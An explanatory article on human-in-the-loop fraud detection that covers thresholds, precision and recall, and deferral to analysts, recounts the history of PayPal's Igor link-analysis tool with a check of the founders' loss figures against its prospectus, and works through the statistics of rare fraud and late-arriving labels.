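# Human-in-the-loop decision support in fraud detection, intelligence analysis and other high-stakes decisions

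## Sorting data for people and deciding without them

Banks, intelligence agencies and hospitals hold far more records than their staff can read, and only a few of those records call for action. Some organisations let software decide cases on its own. Others use software to sort the records so that people can spend their time on the cases that need judgment. Software that selects, ranks or displays information for a person who decides is called decision support. A design is human-in-the-loop if a person makes or confirms the decision before it takes effect.

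The online payment company PayPal moved towards decision support around 2000 with a tool called Igor, and the software company Palantir later brought the idea to intelligence analysis. This history led to the general claim that tools that help people often outperform tools that replace them. Testing that claim requires a few terms from fraud detection and a careful definition of "outperform".

### From a payment to an alert

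A fraud detection system might receive a €400 card payment for a telephone, made at three in the morning, for delivery to an address the cardholder has never used. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category, here fraudulent or honest, usually by first giving it a score. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules in fraud detection systems, describes the common set-up. A model learns from past payments, then gives each new payment a number between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given features such as the amount, hour and address.

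Rules determine from the score whether the system accepts a payment, declines it, or raises an alert, which is a flagged case that waits for review. The simplest rule is a threshold, the score above which the system flags or blocks a payment. Other rules use the features directly. For example, a rule may send every payment above a certain amount to review, whatever its score. Each rule has a priority because two rules can contradict each other.

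Suppose the telephone payment scores 68 on a scale of 0 to 99. The meaning of that score depends on how fraudulent and honest payments are spread over the scale. The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 payments. Its score bands follow the defaults in *Transaction risk prevention*, documentation from the large payment processor Stripe, where elevated risk starts at 65 and high risk at 75.

| Score | Fraudulent | Honest | All |
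|---|---|---|---|
| 75–99 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 65–74 | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| 0–64 | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 payments, 20 are fraudulent, so the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent, is 2%. With the threshold at 65, the system flags 50 payments, of which 15 are fraudulent. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is therefore 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall, the share of all fraudulent payments that the system flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The other 35 flagged payments are false positives, meaning they are harmless.

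Raising the threshold to 75 increases precision to 80% and leaves only two false positives, but recall drops to 40%. No setting catches all the fraud and spares all the honest customers, because the two groups overlap. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly suspected customers to accept for each fraud caught. In *FiFAR*, a synthetic dataset modelled on real bank account applications, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) let the model flag at most 5% of honest applicants and seek the highest recall within that limit. Their model reached 57.9% recall on validation data. They cap false positives because a wrong refusal can leave a person without a bank account or access to credit.

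False positives are much harder to keep down when the base rate is far below 2%, as it is for card payments. Fraud made up roughly 0.015% of card payments by number in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's joint *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). A batch of 1,000 such payments would usually contain no fraud at all. Online merchants report far higher rates, with an average of 3.5% of orders in the survey behind Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026).

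The count also depends on what one accepts as fraud. On Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank, customers contest 0.030% of transactions, and the institutions that review the complaints accept them for 0.0056% of transactions. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) use the accepted cases as the base rate in *PixSim*, a simulator of fraud and review on Pix, and point out that this rate leaves out unreported fraud.

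### One payment, three designs

Under automatic blocking, the company picks a threshold and no one reviews the payments. At a threshold of 65, the system refuses the telephone payment. Across the whole batch, it stops 15 of the 20 frauds and refuses 35 honest customers. At 75, it lets through the telephone payment and 12 of the frauds, and refuses only two honest customers.

Decision support leaves the verdict to an analyst, the person who investigates alerts or data. The software ranks payments by how suspicious they look and shows each one beside whatever else the company knows: earlier orders, the device, and other accounts that use the same delivery address. Most of the remaining work is gathering evidence, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on credit card investigations. The analyst may call the cardholder, or may notice that two payments with low scores share a delivery address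 and so catch fraud that the model missed. A display that lets analysts explore the data has an advantage over a bare list of alerts because they don't depend entirely on the model's alert threshold. But investigating takes time, and an analyst who starts at the top of the ranking will get through some dozens of cases and never see the rest.

A mixed design lets the machine decide the clear cases and pass the others to a person. The rule for handing over a case is called deferral. With the bands in the table, the system blocks 10 payments, accepts 950 and sends 40 to an analyst, including the one for the telephone. If the analyst judged all 40 correctly, the total would be 15 frauds stopped and two honest customers refused. The five frauds with low scores would still go through.

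Stripe's fraud detection product blocks high-risk payments by default. It lets elevated-risk payments through, but merchants on certain plans can have them queued for manual review. In Stripe's example record, the card network has already approved the charge by the time it enters that queue. The reviewer is therefore correcting a decision more than making one, and whether that counts as human-in-the-loop depends on whether the goods have already shipped.

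Alves and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement as common in practice. The model scores a batch of cases, human experts make the final decision on the highest-scoring ones, and the system accepts the rest, so only a person can refuse someone.

Deferral also makes it misleading to compare an analyst's accuracy with a model's. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) explains that fraudulent and honest payments are fairly easy to tell apart in the whole population, but much harder to tell apart among alerts. An analyst who gets 80% of a review queue right may be doing better work than a model that gets 98% of all payments right, because most of the model's cases were easy.

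The division of work between machine and analyst also changes. In *FAA Framework*, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out the investigation itself. The developers tested the system on the payments about which a leading detection model was least certain, the cases that deferral reserves for people.

### What "outperform" can mean

A claim that people with software outperform something can refer to people working alone, to the machine working alone, or to both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of 106 experiments, use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the person alone and "human–AI synergy" for one that beats the person and the machine. Other researchers call synergy complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026)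 defines it by comparing errors on the same set of cases. If *L* stands for the measured error, the condition is

*L*(team) < min{*L*(person), *L*(machine)}.

The easiest test for a person working with a machine is to outperform people working alone. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the person will improve by following its advice every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* questions why a person should then be involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it. Outperforming the machine alone can be just as easy. An expert given a poor classifier may do better than the classifier but worse than the same expert would have done without it.

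People working with an AI can do much better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in each of which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI by itself. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination beat both. A vendor could advertise either result as proof that AI helps people decide, because people did better with the AI in both tasks.

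For payments, there is little point in comparing a human-in-the-loop system with people alone. Pix carried 5.94 billion transactions a month in 2025, and no bank will have staff read them. The more useful test is whether adding analysts improves on automatic blocking with a well-set threshold, since beating a badly set one shows little. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. In the table, blocking at 75 makes 14 errors (12 missed frauds and two refused customers), while blocking at 65 makes 40 (five missed frauds and 35 refused customers). The higher threshold is better if all errors count equally, but the lower one is better once a missed fraud costs about five times as much as a refused customer.

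Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to weigh errors by how serious they are and to report time and money as well. They also consider augmentation the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. That seems fair, as long as nobody cites the result as evidence against automation.

### Cost, speed and accountability

A design can also perform better for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Pix transfers settle within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. In 2025 the official recovery procedure returned only about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims, since thieves move it on within minutes. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator, the payment settles by default if no analyst has decided by then. In one simulation, 52% of alerts under a fixed rule expired before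 an analyst decided. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrive during the day cut the figure to 2%, with no change in the quality of the alerts or the skill of the analysts.

Legislators can allow more time for review. Since 30 October 2024, payment providers in the United Kingdom have been able to delay an outgoing transfer by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is tricking the payer, according to guidance from the financial regulator, the FCA (2024). The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* presented the extra 72 hours as a chance to "break the spell" of a fraudster over a victim. A conversation with the victim may do that in cases where refusing the payment would only lead to a second attempt.

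Cost gives merchants a reason to reduce human review. In Visa's survey of 1,278 merchant professionals, the average share of online orders that staff screen by hand fell from 25% in 2024 to 21% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of merchants who named lower operating costs as their top priority in fraud management rose from 10% to 29%. Staff decline 18% of the orders they screen, so most of their effort goes into approving customers. Finance departments will notice the cost of this work, though it is not necessarily wasted, because an automatic rule might have refused some of those customers.

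Accountability can be another reason to involve a person. Under Stripe's documentation, the merchant is "ultimately responsible" for the payments it accepts, including those that later turn out to be fraudulent, whatever score the software gave. Such a merchant may want a person to look at a large order even if the person is no more accurate than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues add that in high-stakes work such as radiology and bail, people may still be worth including when a machine is cheaper and more accurate on average, if they prevent a few rare and very serious errors.

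### Licklider's partnership

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of this way of dividing work. J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, had kept a log of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the log suggested to him that machines could do the tasks that filled most of a researcher's day and leave the important thinking to the researcher.

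In his scheme, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle very unlikely situations when these arise. He counted this among the operator's most important functions, because many small probabilities can add up to one "much too large to neglect". Machines turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. They should also do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as they profitably can, but with "a clearly secondary status".

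Fraud detection has since reversed that last item, with the classifier matching patterns across every payment before the analyst gets involved. Licklider used "semi-automatic" for systems that had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving people mainly to do what engineers could not automate. He refused to count these systems as symbiosis. A review queue filled with cases the model could not settle looks much like one of them. An analyst who explores the data with the software's help, and can ask it new questions, is closer to what he had in mind.

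Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day, and he argued only for a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would do the best work in partnership. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone might do much military problem-solving by 1980. Licklider used that estimate to allow five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

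## PayPal's fraud losses and the Igor system

PayPal's founders say that people and software working together saved the company from fraud. PayPal launched its payment service in October 1999 and had a million users by mid-April 2000. That summer, thieves were stealing so much money that managers feared the company would not survive. Co-founders Peter Thiel, who returned as chief executive that September, and Max Levchin, who was in charge of technology, have since told the story in a book, talks and interviews. Their account centers on Igor, a tool that helped analysts follow money from account to account. The company's financial filings support part of this account but contradict its most striking number.

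### From a stolen card to a chargeback

In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *PayPal*, Roelof Botha, who joined the company in the spring of 2000, explains its main type of fraud. A thief bought stolen card numbers and wrote a program that opened PayPal accounts and attached the cards to them. The program charged $200 or $300 to each card and pooled the money in another account. The thief then withdrew the total to a bank account and disappeared. Because the program automated most of these steps, the thief could repeat the scheme with any number of cards. One fraudster in Eastern Europe emailed Levchin to boast of creating 20,000 accounts in a day.

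PayPal was a more convenient target than a shop for people with stolen cards because it paid out cash, while goods from a shop usually had to be resold, as Newsweek's *Busting the Web Bandits* (2001) pointed out. PayPal told prosecutors that two Russians, then awaiting trial in Seattle, had taken $100,000 this way.

PayPal discovered the loss only when the real cardholder disputed the charge. The card company then took the money back from PayPal, a reversal known as a chargeback. PayPal (2002) explained in its share prospectus that it lost its fee on a chargeback and was liable for the entire payment. A dispute could arrive as late as six months after the transaction, and until then the fraud looked like a legitimate payment in the company's records. In Stanford eCorner's recorded talk *Coping with Fraud* (2004), Levchin recalled that the company saw no chargebacks in its first six months,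 so he and Thiel concluded that people were fundamentally good. Chargebacks in the second half of 2000 were so frequent that MasterCard fined PayPal.

### What failed before Igor

In *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, Thiel describes how PayPal developed Igor. PayPal had too many payments for staff to check each one, so Levchin's team studied the fraudulent transfers and wrote software to identify and cancel them automatically. Within an hour or two, the thieves would notice and change their tactics, and the software could not adapt. Human analysts were harder to fool, so the engineers rewrote the software to flag the most suspicious transactions and display them clearly for a person to make the final judgement. They named it Igor after a Russian fraudster who had bragged that they would never stop him.

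Newsweek's July 2001 account begins with a different failure, in which reviewers had too many cases and no good way to sort them. PayPal had cut its maximum payment from $500 to $250 and started to verify bank accounts. It also placed holds on all accounts that looked suspicious, and staff investigated them one by one. Cases piled up, customers complained, and the local Better Business Bureau reprimanded the company. Then John Kothanek, a former Marine Corps investigator, joined the team and began suggesting features for Igor, a program that would help reviewers tell suspicious transactions from legitimate ones.

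According to a magazine passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Terrific overview of PayPal* (2001), early versions of Igor led employees to deactivate many legitimate users. These customers could not get through to customer service, and they also complained to the Better Business Bureau. PayPal then narrowed Igor to the most suspicious patterns and staffed a centre in Omaha with more than 400 people, whose duties included correcting false positives by unfreezing accounts.

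All of these failures may have happened, one after another or together. But the claim that PayPal tried automatic cancellation and had to give it up rests mainly on Thiel's book, which appeared some 14 years later. Levchin's interviews support the more general point that thieves adapt. In Sequoia Capital's podcast he says that the fraudster wrote to him several times a week to explain how he had beaten the latest defence, and that PayPal tried hundreds of ideas that did not work. His example, though, is about renaming the fields on PayPal's sign-up form to stop scripts from opening accounts. Jimmy Soni, who wrote *The Founders*, a history of PayPal, describes the same contact with fraudsters in the podcast. His book has a chapter on Igor and the other defences of 2000 and 2001, according to Commoncog's business case study *PayPal*.

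Levchin shares Thiel's view of the division of work. In an interview summarised in davidsnotes' *The All Turtles Podcast Episode 46*, he says that computers are good at repetitive calculation and people are good at recognising patterns, and that he has relied on a loop between the two for 20 years.

PayPal kept automatic screening alongside the hybrid. According to its prospectus, the company screened every card payment with outside software and its own behavioural scores. Igor monitored accounts and transactions for fraudulent money that had got past those screens. The analysts' work therefore came after an automatic filter, an arrangement close to the mixed design described earlier. In his Stanford eCorner talk, Levchin called the system "very numerically-driven" and said it could determine instantly, with a high degree of certainty, whether a customer was moving stolen money.

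Igor's known warning signs were simple. Newsweek mentions payments just under the limit and postcodes that didn't match the telephone area code; the team kept the others secret. Around Christmas 2000, an account set off an alarm because it was receiving unusually many $350 payments. Kothanek's team had to find out what the payments were for, and traced the account to the owner of a website that offered PlayStation 2 consoles during a shortage. PayPal put a hold on the account. The owner had allegedly sold 3,000 consoles and delivered none.

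### Tracing money on a graph

In a press release, PayPal (2002) quoted Levchin as saying that Igor made complex patterns of transactions "transparent to our fraud analysts". The closest public description of how Igor did this is US patent 7,249,094, PayPal's *System and method for depicting on-line transactions*, by Levchin and his colleague Robert Frezza. The patented method is a form of link analysis, which traces and draws the connections between people, accounts, payments or events.

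The software first has to pick a starting transaction. Levchin and Frezza suggest several criteria:

- an amount close to the maximum
- many transactions through one account in a short time
- a request to withdraw a large sum
- heavy use of an account soon after somebody opened it
- a chain of accounts in which each one passes on exactly what it received

From there the software traces the money in both directions. An inflow trace runs backwards to the money's source, perhaps a credit card, and an outflow trace runs forwards to its destination, perhaps a bank account. The software can then trace in the opposite direction from either end. If an inflow trace ends at a card, for example, an outflow trace from that card will show the other payments made with it. Two chains of transactions intersect if they share a user, card or bank account, so a search that starts from one payment can uncover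 a whole network.

The software draws the result as a graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by lines. Each point, or node, is a card, bank account, PayPal account or other party. Each line, or edge, is one transaction. The patent includes a table of possible visual codes:

| On the screen | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Thickness of a line | Amount of money |
| Colour of a line | Period in which the transaction took place |
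| Shape of a node | Type of party, such as a card or user account |
| Colour of a node | A more specific type, or one particular card or bank |
| Pattern or flashing of a line | One network address used for several transactions |

Thieves tend to work fast, so many payments flowing into one account in a single colour suggest fraud, while a mix of colours suggests a business that took its payments over a longer time.

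The analyst can change almost everything about the picture, including by running another trace, adding or removing details, focusing on one part of the graph, and choosing which property each colour or shape represents. After each change, the analyst compares the picture with known or suspected patterns of fraud. If the activity looks fraudulent, the case goes to a formal investigation, possibly by the police. Otherwise, the analyst can drop the case or change the picture and look again.

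Levchin and Frezza show why this freedom matters with an example in which money moves from a card to one account, then to a second account, then out of the system. A customer may have paid a friend who withdrew the money, but a thief with a stolen card and two dummy accounts would leave the same chain of transfers. To tell these apart, the analyst could add the network addresses to see whether one computer made all the transfers, or check whether the two account holders are different people.

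### Tracing a small ring

Suppose a customer opened account H four days ago and now asks to withdraw $968. The request stands out because the sum is large for such a new account. An inflow trace shows that the money came from accounts A, B, C and D, and each had received the same amount from a card shortly before.

The software then traces outwards from the four cards. Card 4, it turns out, also paid account E, which passed the money to account K. An inflow trace from K leads to account F and a fifth card. The invented ring now looks like this:

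| Card | First account | Amount | Second account | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $240 | H | Withdrawal requested |
| 2 | B | $245 | H | Withdrawal requested |
| 3 | C | $235 | H | Withdrawal requested |
| 4 | D | $248 | H | Withdrawal requested |
| 4 | E | $245 | K | Still in K |
| 5 | F | $240 | K | Still in K |

The screen shows five squares for cards, eight circles for PayPal accounts, and a diamond for the withdrawal, with 13 lines between them. The line for the withdrawal is thicker than the other twelve, which are about equally thick. All the lines are the same colour because everything happened in one afternoon.

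The analyst should still consider whether H belongs to an honest auction seller with four customers. Those customers would probably have paid on different days and from different computers, and some would have used their accounts for other things. When the analyst adds network addresses, the lines flash because one computer made every transfer. No money has left the pattern for any other purpose. The analyst blocks the withdrawal and freezes K, which protects $1,453 in total. A rule that looked only at withdrawals would have missed K, because nobody had tried to withdraw anything from it.

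A rule based on payment amount would do little better. According to PayPal's prospectus, 6.3% of its payments in the third quarter of 2000 were between $100 and $250. That is roughly 6,500 payments a day, most of them presumably legitimate.

### Why the patent calls for people

Levchin and Frezza say human attention is needed because of the problem's complexity, the need for flexibility, and the "amorphous nature of fraudulent activity". This fits Thiel's point about opponents who change their methods. Levchin and Frezza also doubted that existing computers could compare every part of every network with every known fraud pattern when PayPal was handling more than 100,000 transactions a day. Even the 13 transactions in the small ring can form 8,191 different groups, and each additional transaction roughly doubles the number.

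The second reason has weakened as computers have become faster, and it never ruled out automation. In the patent, software can make the first selection of suspect transactions and recognise patterns that exactly match known frauds. Levchin and Frezza write that the comparison with fraud patterns could be partly or fully automatic, and they mention versions that present transactions in a form meant for computers. They wanted people to do the parts that software could not yet do well, as in the systems Licklider called semi-automatic.

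The design also needs time for analysis. PayPal's patent describes holding a transaction until the analysis is complete, or delaying all large withdrawals for a period such as one day. A day is much longer than the half hour or hour that a bank has on Pix. The delay gives the analyst a good chance to stop a thief who already has the money in PayPal, but it also makes every honest customer with a large withdrawal wait.

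### How much PayPal was losing

Levchin said in the Stanford eCorner talk that PayPal was losing "something like 12 million a month in fraud in June 2000". Soni puts the losses at more than $10 million a month at one point, and Thiel's book gives a similar figure. Mixpanel's *In Data We Trust*, a company blog post about Levchin, describes losses of millions of dollars every week.

PayPal's prospectus shows that these figures cannot be right. PayPal set aside $7.7 million for transaction losses in the first nine months of 2000, or 1.08% of the $718 million that customers sent. In the same months of 2001, it set aside $9.7 million, or 0.42% of $2.3 billion. These sums cover disputes with merchants and unpaid debts as well as stolen cards. Customers sent about $83 million a month in the second quarter of 2000, so a loss of $12 million a month would have been over 14% of all payments.

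The amounts set aside were estimates and might have been too low at first, but by the time PayPal published its prospectus in February 2002, it also knew the actual chargebacks. Before any recoveries, unauthorised card use in 2000 led to $8.9 million in chargebacks. Disputes with merchants added $5.1 million, and unauthorised use of bank accounts added $0.3 million. The total for the year, $14.3 million, was not much more than Levchin's figure for one month. The worst episode of card fraud lasted from July to October and cost $5.7 million.

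The quarterly accounts suggest a possible source for the founders' figure. The last column below shows PayPal's operating loss excluding two non-cash expenses, stock-based pay and the write-down of goodwill and similar assets.

| Quarter | Payments ($m) | Loss rate | Set aside for losses, per month ($m) | Operating loss before these charges, per month ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2000 | 249 | 1.04% | 0.9 | 10.9 |
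| Jul–Sep 2000 | 423 | 1.21% | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| Oct–Dec 2000 | 544 | 0.61% | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Jan–Mar 2001 | 643 | 0.48% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Apr–Jun 2001 | 747 | 0.33% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Jul–Sep 2001 | 925 | 0.45% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Oct–Dec 2001 | 1,206 | 0.42% | 1.7 | profit of 0.9 |

PayPal was losing a total of $10.9 million a month in the second quarter of 2000 and $12.6 million a month in the third. Levchin mentioned his $12 million while describing how fast PayPal was using up its money, so he and others may have later remembered the total loss as the fraud loss. This is a guess that nothing in the prospectus confirms, but the numbers are close. Transaction losses made up about 8% of the total in the second quarter and 14% in the third. PayPal was spending more on card processing, sign-up bonuses and an internet banking business that it soon closed.

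The bonuses that fake accounts collected were too small to account for the gap. PayPal spent $13.6 million on bonuses in the first nine months of 2000. Even if fraudsters had collected all of it, bonuses and transaction losses together would have totaled $21.3 million in that period.

Another insider's figure fits the accounts much better. According to Plaid's *PayPal's history of fighting fraud*, Eric Jackson, PayPal's former marketing director, wrote in his book *The PayPal Wars* that the company was once losing $2,300 an hour to fraud. That is about $1.7 million a month, which matches what PayPal was setting aside in the third quarter of 2000.

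Levchin's percentages also need care because they differ. In the 2004 talk, he gave both 0.55% and 0.37% as the fraud rate at the end of 2001, while the prospectus gives 0.42% for the last quarter of that year. He put the rate at the time of the talk at 0.27% and still falling. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he recalled a rate of 0.19% when he left PayPal, which was before the talk. Some of these figures may cover different kinds of loss, but all are consistent with a fall of more than half from a rate above 1%.

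### How much of the improvement was due to Igor

The loss rate halved between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, and Igor was in use by Christmas. But PayPal introduced several other defences at about the same time.

PayPal introduced an early CAPTCHA, a test that asks new users to type a distorted word that people can read and programs cannot. Levchin says the number of new accounts immediately fell by 50%. The账户 totals in PayPal's prospectus show no such drop, growing by 1.4 to 1.8 million in every quarter from April 2000 to September 2001. The fall may have been brief, or PayPal may have left many fake accounts out of its totals. Still, the test made it harder to open thousands of accounts, and it didn't require an analyst.

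To verify a bank account, PayPal made two small random deposits and asked the user to report the amounts, which only somebody with access to the account could see. Stricter limits on payments also reduced what a thief could take from each card. When PayPal raised the limit for senders without a verified bank account from $250 to $1,000 in June 2001, it warned investors that losses might increase. The loss rate rose from 0.33% to 0.45% in the next quarter, although other causes could also explain the increase.

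Customers were also paying less often by credit card, the main source of losses. Cards funded 76.7% of payment volume in the first nine months of 2000 and 51.1% a year later. If all losses came from card payments and the loss per dollar charged stayed the same, this shift would have reduced the loss rate from 1.08% to about 0.72%, a little over half of the actual fall. Those assumptions are too simple, but the calculation shows that a large part of the improvement may have had nothing to do with catching thieves. PayPal named the shift as one cause, along with its risk team, its controls and its own technology, but did not estimate their separate effects.

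Thiel goes further in *Zero to One* and credits Igor with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002. The company had lost $29.3 million in the same quarter a year earlier, but transaction losses made up only $3.1 million of that. Another $16.4 million came from writing down goodwill and similar assets, and a new accounting rule ended most of this charge on 1 January 2002. Revenue had also grown quickly.

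Even so, the founders were right that PayPal could not have prospered without controlling fraud. If the loss rate had stayed at its peak of 1.21%, losses in the last quarter of 2001 would have been about $14.6 million instead of $5.1 million. PayPal earned $3.2 million that quarter before non-cash charges, so the extra losses would have turned that profit into a loss of more than $6 million.

Thiel says that analysts using Igor did better than a fully automatic system, but neither he nor Levchin gives a figure for the automatic software that Igor replaced. PayPal's public descriptions of Igor also do not include its precision, its recall or the number of alerts that analysts handled. A proper comparison would test both systems on the same payments over the same period, with equally up-to-date rules, and would include the cost of the analysts and of wrongly frozen accounts.

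There is better evidence that Igor helped people who were already reviewing cases. When staff investigated every suspicious account in turn, they fell far behind. By July 2001 PayPal had a 75-member antifraud team for 180,000 transactions a day, or 2,400 per member. The team could work only because software chose which transactions to look at.

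## Why automatic classifiers alone fell short

PayPal's engineers concluded that software should flag suspicious payments and people should decide whether they were fraudulent. They saw several obstacles to full automation, some of which affect any search for rare cases. Fraud is rare, and missing a fraudulent payment has a very different cost from blocking a legitimate one. A company learns late, if at all, whether a payment was fraudulent. Thieves change their methods, and much of the evidence lies in connections between payments that look harmless individually. Payment companies have since built models that reduce most of these obstacles, and software now approves or declines most card payments in a fraction of a second.

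### Rare fraud and false alarms

A classifier can be right about nearly every honest payment and still be wrong about most of the payments it flags. Let *π* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest payments that the system flags. Out of *N* payments, *πN* are fraudulent and the system flags *rπN* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are honest, and the system flags *f*(1 − *π*)*N* of those. In the ratio for precision, *N* cancels out, which leaves

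precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If 0.5% of 171,000 daily payments, close to PayPal's volume in 2001, were fraudulent, there would be 855 frauds and 170,145 honest payments a day. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 770 of the frauds and 3,400 of the honest payments, so its precision would be about 18%. If the company blocked every flagged payment, more than four in five of the customers it refused would be honest.

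Catching the remaining frauds would raise precision only slightly, to 20%. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more, but that rate has to fall further when the base rate of fraud is lower. In the table, recall stays at 90% and volume at 171,000 payments a day.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 770 | 3,403 | 18% |
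| 0.5% | 0.5% | 770 | 851 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 154 | 3,417 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 154 | 171 | 47% |
| 0.015% | 2% | 23 | 3,419 | 0.7% |
| 0.015% | 0.1% | 23 | 171 | 12% |

The fourth row is close to the figures in Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from 2023. It puts fraud at about one in 1,000 payments and reports that Stripe's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. If both figures describe the same payments, a million payments include 1,000 fraudulent ones, and the system blocks 999 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. The last two rows use the base rate for European card payments.

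Overall accuracy doesn't show the problem. The classifier in the first row gets 98% of payments right. A program that accepted every payment would stop no fraud, yet it would get 99.5% right because only 0.5% of payments are fraudulent. Whether the classifier is better than that program depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

### The price of each mistake

Let *C* be the cost of blocking an honest payment and *L* the loss from letting a fraud through. Suppose a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent. Blocking it costs the company *C* if the customer is honest, or (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Accepting it costs *L* if it is a fraud, or *pL* on average. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

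*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A shop that sells a €400 phone might earn €40 on it, so refusing an honest buyer costs €40. A fraud costs the shop the €360 it paid for the phone plus, say, a €15 dispute fee. The shop should therefore block an order when the probability of fraud exceeds 40/(40 + 375), or about 10%. A software company that sells a €400 licence might spend only €20 on serving each customer. It loses €380 by refusing an honest buyer and €35, including the same dispute fee, by accepting a fraud, so it should block an order only when the probability of fraud exceeds about 92%.

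Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's data and machine learning work, describes the same contrast in *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, a podcast interview hosted by Patrick McKenzie. Sellers of physical goods lean towards blocking, while software companies usually accept some extra fraud to gain more honest sales. Services for sending email are one exception. McKenzie points out that a fraudster who gets into one can use it to send spam. Mail providers may then start to reject messages from the service's honest customers too, which makes *L* far larger than the price of a subscription.

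Under this formula, a precision of 18% can be high enough to make blocking profitable for one company and too low for another. If all 4,173 flagged payments were for telephones, blocking them would cost the shop about €136,000 in lost profit and save it about €289,000 in fraud. The shop would come out ahead even though most of the refused customers were honest. For the software company, the same policy would cost €1.29 million and save €27,000. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a company needs human reviewers. It does mean that blocking would refuse many honest customers, and *C* includes their trouble only if the company decides to count it. According to Sands, more than half of American cardholders have a good payment wrongly declined each year.

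The formula also requires *p* to be a true probability. If only 3% of the payments that a model scores at 10% are fraudulent, the telephone shop will refuse too many people. To check the scores, the company has to know which payments were fraudulent.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Disputes can arrive months after a payment, as PayPal learned, so a model that engineers train today cannot learn much from last week's payments.

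A company never learns whether a payment it declined was fraudulent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online shopping, where a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if the merchant accepts it. This gap in the data is called the selective labels problem, and it arises because people see the true outcome only for cases that they let through or investigated.

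In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud system, Manapat explains how missing outcomes can make the next model worse. At the end of 2013, engineers train a model on payments from January to September and test it on payments from October, leaving out the last 60 days to give disputes time to come in. The model does well, so they use it to block every payment that scores above 50. A year later they repeat the procedure with newer data and get a much worse model. The first model had been blocking the clearest frauds, so their outcomes were missing from the data for the second. Manapat says that thieves do change their behaviour, which people often blame for the decline, but that this cannot explain such a large one.

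His remedy is to let a random 5% of the high-scoring payments through and see which are fraudulent. In his invented example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the threshold of 50. The company accepts 5,000 of these, and 4,000 are fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each accepted payment represents 20, so there are about 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it and go through as usual. Recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the experiment, the company would know only about the 10,000 frauds it had missed.

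The same weights correct the training data, where each high-scoring payment that got through counts 20 times. A company can also save money by accepting more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any that score near 100. Each accepted payment's weight is then one divided by its probability of acceptance, so a payment with a 1 in 100 chance of getting through counts 100 times.

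The method works, but the company has to pay for fraud it could have stopped, which came to 4,000 cases in Manapat's example. A smaller experiment costs less but gives a less certain estimate. Someone on the risk team has to decide how much the estimate is worth.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested the detection system *SR-Fraud* on payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They point out that missing outcomes are also lopsided, because missed frauds eventually come to light while wrongly blocked payments do not. A system that learns only from confirmed outcomes therefore gets far more evidence for blocking more payments than for blocking fewer. To estimate what would have happened to blocked payments, Tan and colleagues use similar payments that scored just below the threshold and went through. This gives cautious guidance near the threshold but little information about payments with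 very high scores.

Investigating blocked payments can supply some of the missing outcomes without releasing the money. For example, an analyst can call the cardholder and add the answer to the training data. Stripe uses manual reviews as one source of labels for card testing, in which thieves make tiny payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work, according to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*. People may therefore help an automatic system by supplying labels, even when they decide none of its cases.

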